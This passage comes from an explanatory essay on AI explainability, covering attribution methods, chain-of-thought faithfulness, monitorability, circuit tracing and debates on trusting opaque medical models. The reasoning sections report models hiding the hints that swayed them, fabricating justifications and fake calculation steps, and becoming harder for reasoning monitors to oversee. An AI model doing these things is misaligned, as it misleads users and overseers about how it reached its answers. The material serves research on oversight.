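Gradient methods need less computation. A word has no brightness to adjust, as a pixel does, so software uses its embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts each token. If "Dallas" had the embedding (2, −1) and the slopes of the score for "Austin" were (0.5, 0.2), gradient times input would give the word 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) points out that the gradient cannot pass back through a long stretch of text that the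 model wrote on the way to its answer, because the model draws each token at random and a random draw has no slope.

Tests of these attributions have problems similar to those of tests of saliency maps. Some tests keep each word with a probability that depends on its attribution and check whether the answer stays the same. If a method gives every word in the Dallas prompt a score of 0.9, the test keeps nearly all of the prompt and the answer stays the same, even though the method hasn't singled out any words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by comparing methods that keep the same amount of the input on average. In that comparison, some methods picked out a few words that were enough for the answer, others covered most of what it depended on, and others gave high scores to words throughout the input.

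What a model learned in training can also interfere with tests of explanations. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that each attribution method had selected and measured how much the output changed. This test could only partly evaluate the methods, because models can write plausible text without the source. For example, a model that has learned the capital of Texas will answer "Austin" whichever sentences are removed.

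*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that two familiar objections to explanation methods also apply to text. Gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes, and removing words creates inputs unlike the training data. The paper proposes training the model on prompts with masked words so that missing words become normal input, but this doesn't help someone who has only a finished model.

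### Reasoning that the model writes

Many people would ask the model why it answered "Austin", and it might reply that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. This justification cannot have caused the answer, because the model wrote it afterwards. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It becomes part of the model's input, so the answer can depend on it, but it may not correctly describe how the model reached the answer.

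Researchers usually test this with hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, and look only at the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option:

faithfulness rate = cases where the reasoning mentions the hint / cases where the answer switched

For the Dallas question, the hint might be "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is Houston." If the model switches to "Houston" and its reasoning covers only the city's size, the reasoning omits the hint that changed the answer.

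Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They showed that a suggested answer, or a pattern in the positions of the right answers in earlier examples, could shift a model's predictions without appearing in its explanations. Their models were not trained to reason at length. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models from three companies mentioned such hints more often than seven ordinary models, which rarely did. The reasoning models' rate varied greatly with the kind of hint.

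The improved explanations were still unreliable. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the models often invented arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

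*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Small differences between models mean little, because three automatic methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

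In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as models suppressing the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't see the hint acknowledged.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) edited the reasoning itself by inserting sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into a model's working, and the answers changed to match. When the inserted sentence was extreme, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed its influence in 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 1.0%. When it was plausible, the rates were 35.3% and 14.2%. The written reasoning therefore helped determine the answers, but the models' explanations of their answers were usually wrong.

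*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) separates two ways in which a model's account of its sources can fail. The model may omit a source that influenced its answer, or falsely attribute the answer to one that didn't. The scoring gives 0.5 both to a model that always lists every source and to one that never lists any, so neither habit counts as honest. The paper reports that models can improve when trained on counterfactuals, which compare answers with and without a source.

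### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one, since any short text about a calculation with billions of parameters has to leave things out. They gave three small models questions with hints, and the hint test classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same cases. One replaces the whole reasoning text with three dots and checks whether the answer changes, which would show that the text mattered. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of the cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%.

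They also found that a hint can influence a model's answer through its reasoning without being mentioned there. The professor's opinion might lead a model to write that Houston has the most government offices, and that sentence might then lead it to answer "Houston". The reasoning is then part of the cause of the answer, but a reader would never guess that the professor's opinion played a part.

They also argue that models are more likely to mention the hint when given more attempts. They sampled many responses and estimated the probability that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 with 16 attempts. But a model that mentions the hint in only 10% of independent attempts has an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16. A user normally reads one response, and nine times in ten that response would not mention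 the hint. For the other two kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not make the rest of the text false, and they don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful. But an omission can be as harmful as a falsehood to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. A person who read only about government offices might not check the answer "Houston", but would if they knew it came from a stranger's opinion.

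### Monitoring written reasoning in 2026

Companies also use written reasoning to supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. The reasoning does not have to be fully faithful for this. Even if it omits many influences, it can still reveal that an agent is about to do something its user has forbidden. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) counts actions and outputs as evidence, as well as reasoning.

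That safeguard is getting weaker. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that monitoring depends on were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

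Models now need to write less. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" without writing any steps, so a monitor has nothing to read, and newer models can do the same with much harder problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about six minutes for the models it had tested before.

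Models have also become better at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, in OpenAI's tests on reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed them in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. These figures measure what models can do when told to. UK AISI found the same trend but gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. It also found that models still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

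OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a value of 4 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's design also help models solve more without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text that other models wrote can both make it easier for a model to control its written reasoning. OpenAI calls the abilities to work without writing and to control the reasoning imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, since a model that can work without writing may still write. It nevertheless concludes that more intelligent models will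 be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

A monitor can also be misled by the reasoning it reads. In a British security simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's work and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. When it also received the full written reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI has not explained the drop in detection or said how many records the comparison covered, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In other tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

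### Tracing the steps inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations instead of the text. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the Dallas prompt with a method they call attribution graphs. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the first. It uses about 30 million units that tend to have one meaning each. The researchers call these units features, but this section calls them internal features to distinguish them from parts of the input. A person labels each one by reading the texts that activate it.

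A graph then shows which internal features influenced which others on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, explains how to build this graph. In an invented example, the score for "Austin" is 6, with 3 from features for "Texas", 1.5 from features that favour naming a capital, 0.5 directly from "Dallas" and 1 from error nodes. Error nodes represent whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them.

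The real graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". It also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests that the model partly relied on a memorised association. An attribution to the input could only have credited "Dallas" and "capital". The graph adds the intermediate step, "Texas", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues checked this step in the original model. Suppressing the internal features for "Dallas" made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the network without changing the prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

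Researchers also used graphs to check written reasoning. They asked the model for a result that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that somebody had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model changed its written working to arrive at them. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 whatever answer they suggested.

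This is stronger evidence than a hint test because it shows how the false working arose. But the researchers already suspected what they would find, and the graph could not show why the model used the suggestion at all. The method copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on, but doesn't explain them. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases are successes. Each graph also covers only one token, so explaining a 5,000-token chain of thought could take 5,000 graphs.

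### Forecasting behaviour without an explanation

People often want an explanation so that they can predict what a model will do next. Levy and colleagues train a separate model to make such predictions directly from a single run. Their forecaster reads the prompt, the reasoning and the answer of a reasoning model and predicts either of two things:

- Rerun consistency is the probability that another run on the same prompt gives the same answer.
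- Counterfactual sensitivity is how much less often the model would give that answer if somebody removed a particular part of the prompt.

The researchers calculate the training labels by running the model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened version, so no human labeling is needed. If nine of ten runs on the Dallas question answered "Austin" and one answered "Houston", the consistency of an "Austin" run would be 8/9, since eight of the nine other runs agree with it. For the "Houston" run it would be 0. If all ten runs answered "Austin", but only two did after the researchers removed the clause about Dallas, the sensitivity to that clause would be 0.8.

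The forecaster starts as a copy of the model whose behaviour it predicts, and the researchers then retrain all of it. For counterfactual sensitivity, they add a second copy of the prompt after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so the forecaster can use the reasoning to assess each part of the prompt only in this second copy.

They compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, much larger models that read the same runs as ordinary text, and with two simple signals from inside the model. The scores below are rank correlations with the real behaviour of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B:

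| Method | Counterfactual sensitivity | Rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.653 | 0.740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.522 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.417 | 0.224 |
| Attention from the answer to the prompt | 0.016 | not applicable |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | not applicable | 0.206 |

The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the large models' estimated computation. The attention weights were almost useless, which fits the earlier doubts about treating them as an explanation.

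Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning carries information that a plain reading misses, but their results support this for only one of the two tasks. On another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, leaving out the reasoning lowered the correlation for rerun consistency from 0.568 to 0.316. For counterfactual sensitivity, the forecaster with the second copy of the prompt reached a correlation of 0.723 with the reasoning and 0.714 without it. It had learned almost entirely from the prompt and the answer which parts of a prompt affect this model.

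Forecasters also transfer poorly to new kinds of question. One trained on two datasets predicted rerun consistency on a third, a set of logic puzzles, with a correlation of 0.005. After up to 600 further training steps on the puzzles, the correlation rose to 0.438. Both target models were small, and running a large model ten times on every prompt and every shortened version would take far more compute.

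Even so, forecasting has an advantage over the other methods, because anyone can check a forecast by running the model again. A company could use forecasts to send inconsistent answers to a person for review, without knowing what causes the inconsistency. It would still need another way to find consistent mistakes, because a model that wrongly answered "Houston" on every run would get a high consistency score.

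## Must a model be explained before its results are trusted?

In the user studies, explanations rarely helped people spot a wrong answer. In the audits, a look at how a model behaved often started the search that uncovered a shortcut. The case for examining a model first draws on the audits:

1. A test record shows how often a model is right only under the conditions of the test.
2. A model that relies on a shortcut can earn a good record under those conditions and fail under others.
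3. People can expose the shortcut by examining how the model behaves.
4. Ordinary accuracy tests cannot do the same job.
5. People should therefore examine how a model behaves before they trust its results.

Examining a model can mean reading its formula, calculating attributions, or changing an input and running the model again. Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 2, which the pneumonia classifier illustrates. Most disagreement is about premises 3 and 4. People often leave premise 4 unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. If a test at the second hospital reveals that the classifier relies on the marker, the buyer doesn't need a heatmap.

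### Drugs that nobody understands

The philosopher Alex John London argued against premise 4 in 2019. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes his argument as a comparison with medicine, which also produces tools that work before anyone knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Regulators accept drugs like these after randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. London thinks regulators should judge AI models by the same standard, so a model that had passed proper trials would need no explanation.

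Doctors have also been misled by explanations. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made a recurrence less likely, until trials showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because more people in this group developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

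Requiring an explanation can also lead to deaths if it makes a hospital choose a less accurate model. Suppose 300 of the people a hospital screens have a disease. A black-box model that detects 90% of cases would miss 30 people, while an interpretable model that detects 85% would miss 45.

The asthma rule from the 1990s looks like a counterexample, because people found the danger by reading a model. A defender of testing can fairly reply, much as Caruana did, that the rule was correct about who dies under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been using it to decide whom to send home without testing it for that purpose. But that test would have revealed the danger by sending asthmatics home, and some of them might have died. Reading the rule harmed nobody, so there can be a good reason to examine the model first, even if testing would eventually find the same fault.

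### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend black boxes using reliabilism, a theory developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a bus coming is justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about how eyes work. Durán and Jongsma call their version for computers computational reliabilism. Their example is an AI system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system reliably gives the right dose, medical staff are justified in believing its next answer, although none of them can follow the calculation.

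Staff still need some reason to think the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence:

- verification against known solutions and validation against experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result comes from the core of a model or from one of its simplifying assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses of similar methods
- the judgement of experts

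They also attack premise 3 directly. Suppose a hospital uses a heatmap program to explain its classifier. The doctor sees a convincing picture, but she needs a reason to believe that it describes the classifier. The heatmap program, like the classifier, is too complicated to follow, and explaining it with another program would raise the same problem.

This regress affects only explanations that need a separate program, not a points-based score that anyone can add up or the test of painting over a marker and running the classifier again. A reliabilist can't treat the regress as fatal even for heatmaps, because if a good record is enough to justify trust in an opaque classifier, it should also be enough for an opaque heatmap program. The stronger objection to heatmaps is that several popular methods have a poor record in faithfulness tests.

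Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a justified belief settles what a doctor should do. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first.

### A high score that Durán rejects

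Under reliabilism, a good score is not enough to justify trusting a model's results. Durán (2025) writes in *Beyond transparency* that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a tendency to give true answers over an appropriate range of cases. His example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people in ID photographs as criminals or non-criminals. It had an AUC of 0.954 on about 1,850 photographs. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting.

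Durán takes the AUC to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but an AUC is not a share of right answers. His main objection, which doesn't depend on the figure, is that whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any accepted theory of crime. He therefore wants evidence beyond technical performance that developers have built established scientific knowledge into the system and that the relevant communities have debated and tested its results.

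His conclusion about the network is surely right, but it fits awkwardly with his definition, on which a reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time. Taken literally, this means a face classifier that stayed accurate everywhere would be reliable, with or without a theory of crime. A more natural suspicion is that the network would not stay accurate, perhaps because the two sets of photographs differed in some irrelevant way. Premise 3 applies to this suspicion, which one could check by changing the backgrounds or the lighting and running the network again.

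Durán also cites the asthma case as evidence that accuracy and scientific knowledge are not sufficient, because doctors and developers made different assumptions about the care patients would receive. But people found this mismatch only because they could read one of the models. Explanations can also provide material for debate among experts, his third kind of evidence, which often needs it.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats reliability as a source of "defeasible reasons" to use an output, meaning reasons that later evidence can override. Discovering that the X-ray classifier relies on the marker would be such evidence. On this view, a doctor may start from the classifier's track record, but she can't ignore what an examination of the classifier finds.

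### When the record goes out of date

Critics of reliabilism have mostly defended premise 1. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer algorithm that has learned to associate one postcode with severe cancers, because a toxic factory stands there. The association holds until the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. After that, the algorithm rates too many doubtful scans from that postcode as severe, and patients may have unnecessary operations. The error is hard to notice, because a surgeon who removes a harmless tumour never finds out that it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials, and not the evidence Durán and Jongsma list, would reveal the overtreatment. Examining the algorithm could also help in this example, since changing the postcode and running it again would show how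 much the postcode affected the rating.

They also point out that the comparison with aspirin is imperfect. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Grote makes a similar point about place. Researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over from a trial to ordinary hospitals if the trial included the right kinds of patients, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras or the patients differ. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease beat specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Trials of AI models therefore provide weaker evidence than drug trials do about results at other hospitals.

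Grote also finds computational reliabilism too vague. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable system by comparison with an unreliable one whose earlier successes were luck. If the comparison is a coin toss, a system right 55% of the time would count as reliable, though no hospital should use it. Grote wants the theory to specify how accurate and how robust a medical model must be. A system's overall record also may not be enough to decide whether to trust a particular result, as with the models that never reported a collapsed lung.

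When a doctor and a system disagree, reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable, but that would require a track record for both. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that the theory cannot yet resolve such conflicts.

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a reliable model can fail to give its user knowledge. It compares the problem to Gettier cases, in which someone has good reasons for a true belief but is right by luck, such as a person who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the correct time. A doctor at the first X-ray hospital may be in a similar position. The classifier labels an X-ray "pneumonia", the patient has pneumonia, and the 90% record supports the belief. But the classifier would have given the same answer for a patient with a marker and healthy lungs. The doctor's lack of knowledge may not matter that day,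 since the patient still receives the right treatment, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to use the classifier somewhere else.

Durán and Jongsma answered their critics in *Response to our reviewers* (2021). They say their list of evidence was never complete and that others can add to it, for example by measuring a system's uncertainty. They accept that how much weight AI should have in treatment decisions is an open question. They write that doctors need not become programmers but should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good.

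The reply leaves two objections unanswered. It does not discuss reliability that lapses, as in the case of the closed factory. Véliz and colleagues had also pointed out that the original article calls transparency unnecessary in one place and "necessary, although not sufficient" in another. The reply repeats that computational reliabilism is an alternative to transparency but does not explain the second statement.

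### Vouching for a single decision

Other critics challenge premise 3 in bedside care, where explanations seem most useful. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanations can fail and mislead doctors about individual patients. It recommends thorough validation and advises against requiring medical AI to be explainable.

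Part of the problem is that a heatmap shows where in the image the model responded but not what it responded to, so the doctor has to infer that. If a map highlights the lower left lung and the doctor sees cloudiness there, the doctor may assume that the model did too. But the model may have responded to the image's sharpness, or to a tube that another doctor had inserted as treatment. The doctor's own reading of the film then looks like independent confirmation of the model's result. Harvard Catalyst quotes a similar conclusion from the 2022 benchmark, that saliency maps "are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

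These are good reasons not to treat a heatmap as a second opinion. They matter less for an audit, in which someone looks at hundreds of maps and tests any pattern with edited images. If one map in ten is wrong, a doctor with one patient may be badly misled, but an auditor would still notice that most of the maps were bright in the same corner. The edited images are needed to detect a more serious kind of error, one that affects every map in the same way.

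### Criteria for robust explanations

If explanations are to support trust, somebody has to decide which explanations are good enough. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose to judge them by consistency, since researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare them with. They start with one method at a time. A method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases:

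if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

Here z₁ and z₂ are two inputs with the model's outputs for them, and X(z) is the method's explanation of z. The distance between two cases is d′, the distance between two explanations is d, and the Greek letters are tolerances that depend on the context. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions to the second rule, because two different cases can have the same explanation. They apply similar rules to whole models. Only methods that pass go on to the next test. It checks whether several methods with the same goal agree, and whether they stop agreeing when they explain clearly different cases.

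Popular methods fail these tests:

| Requirement | Failure that Schuster and Boge cite |
|---|---|
| Similar explanations for similar cases | Adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of saliency map, although the network's prediction stayed the same |
| Different explanations for different cases | Many saliency maps looked alike for trained and random networks, and maps for two unrelated classes of the same dog photograph were almost identical |
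| Agreement between methods | LIME and SHAP rarely agreed in some studies |

Schuster and Boge regard the criteria as necessary for trust but not sufficient, since methods can agree and all be wrong. They also say that nobody has yet measured how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct.

Even if the criteria are treated only as necessary conditions, they can reject correct explanations, such as the opposite advice that was right for the loan applicants who asked for $9,999 and $10,001.

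The rule for whole models has a related weakness, because Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing outputs will usually be enough to decide whether two models are similar. The models x₁ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ gave the same output for every record in the data, so they would count as similar. Marginal Shapley values would then fail the rule because they correctly distinguish the two models, while conditional Shapley values would pass even though they hide the difference. Schuster and Boge also allow more detailed comparisons, which seem essential when searching for shortcuts.

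### From the model to the world

Suppose a model is reliable and its explanation faithful. A scientist might then conclude that the explanation shows how nature works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this does not follow, however good the model and the explanation are. They describe a chain:

phenomenon ← model ← explanation

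A model approximates a phenomenon, and an explanation approximates the model. Researchers establish a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows how the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Oh and Jin make this argument through three cases.

Their first case is the COVID-19 classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues studied. Saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the letter that marks the left or right side of the body on an X-ray. Swapping that letter between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps had correctly shown that the model relied on it. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. But the maps marked the letter the same way they marked cloudy lungs. Only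 people who knew what radiologists look for, and where the X-rays came from, could tell that the letter was the spurious one.

In the second case, the shortcut works everywhere that anyone can test. Suppose technicians always position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that detects the disease and a model that detects the position would then give identical predictions for every available patient, and testing at another hospital with the same habit wouldn't distinguish them. This case is the clearest support for premise 4. A patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person could reveal the difference. To get such a case, researchers would have to edit a film or find a ward that positions everybody the same way. Either way, they must already suspect that position matters and know that it isn't part of the disease.

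In the third case, the model uses no shortcut and matches the phenomenon on every input, but it reaches the result by a different process. Suppose the liver removes half of a drug and the kidneys then remove half of what is left, so a quarter of the dose remains. One model, whose only input is the dose, multiplies it by 0.5 twice. Another multiplies it once by 0.25. Both are always right, but a faithful explanation of the second model would describe a single step that removes three quarters of the drug, while the body uses two steps. A scientist who happened to have the first model would reach a true conclusion about the two steps, but only by luck, because her evidence would be no better than that of a colleague who had the second.

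Oh and Jin argue that developers would not solve this problem by building the right structure into the model, for example by forcing it to have a liver step and a kidney step. The explanation would then show two steps because the developers had put them there, and the knowledge would have come from physiology, not the model. How the model carries out each step would also remain unexplained, so the same problem would return at a finer level of detail.

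Oh and Jin agree with reliabilists that a good record can justify belief in a prediction, though they object to conclusions about mechanisms. An explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but the suggestion deserves attention only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better understood systems, or leads to an experiment. For the drug, doctors could measure how much of a dose remains in patients whose kidneys have failed. Finding half the dose instead of a quarter would rule out the single step.

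One could argue that a model's record should include its predictions about such experiments, and a good enough record would then reveal something about structure. The remaining disagreement is whether to call the experiments part of the record or outside evidence, and someone has to run them in either case.

### Three uses of a result

The argument for examining a model before trusting its results leads to different conclusions for a doctor acting on a prediction, an auditor checking the model, and a scientist using it to learn about the world.

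The doctor needs to know whether the prediction is likely to be right for this kind of patient in this hospital. If the hospital has tested the model on enough of its own recent patients, and repeats the test, the results cover the relevant conditions. Premise 4 then fails, because ordinary testing is enough. Premise 3 also gives the doctor little help, because explanations rarely improved people's decisions about wrong outputs. So London and the reliabilists are right about this use.

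Their conclusion is less secure when nobody can confirm the true answers, when conditions are changing, or when a patient belongs to a group too small for the model's accuracy to be measured separately. It also doesn't cover choices that depend on what the patient values. Véliz and colleagues describe a black box that recommends chemotherapy. The patient can't find out whether the recommendation puts a longer life ahead of less pain, and a record of the model's accuracy wouldn't show this.

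An auditor wants to know how the model could fail in conditions that nobody has tested yet. The auditor can't learn this from the model's record in past conditions, because two models with the same record can fail in different places. Premise 4 therefore holds, and the case for examining the model first is strongest here. But the examination doesn't have to produce an explanation. The hospital staff learned what they needed by painting over the marker and running the classifier again, and the regress argument doesn't undermine that test.

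In *Explainable machine learning practices*, Ratti and Graves (2022) develop London's position and argue that regulators need an account of how developers built a medical tool, including the reasons for their technical choices and the values behind them. A record of the sources of the training films would have shown, before anyone made a heatmap, that most of the pneumonia cases came from the portable machine.

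A scientist can accept the whole argument and still not be justified in drawing a conclusion about nature, because examining a model shows only how the model works. Durán's example of good practice fits this view. In 2020, researchers used software from the company BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it identified the arthritis drug baricitinib. Its graph of known biological relationships linked the drug to two proteins that help viruses enter cells. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm some patients, and the researchers accepted limits on its use. The graph had given them a reason to test the drug, but the evidence that it could help came from further laboratory tests.

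### What official texts ask for

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks organisations to think about explanation before they choose a model. It advises them to prefer interpretable models for data about people's behaviour or social characteristics, where discrimination is a risk. It accepts that more complex models may suit biological or physical data, and that organisations should give great weight to accuracy, reliability and robustness in safety-critical uses. They should use a black box only after considering its risks, and only with additional tools that explain it well enough for the purpose. They should also record why they chose it, and tell staff and the people affected that these tools do not give a full picture. The ICO's position is close to premise 5 for decisions about people, but gives testing a larger role in medicine.

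The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. It describes methods for meeting the needs of groups such as developers, policymakers and users at each stage of a system's life, and gives guidance on choosing among explanation methods. It is not a law.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, a person has the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision with serious consequences, such as a refusal of credit. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must describe, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

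The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision. This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so the date may have changed and may depend on the kind of system. These rights concern explanations given after a decision. A lender could satisfy them by clearly explaining each refusal and still not know whether its model would remain accurate next year.
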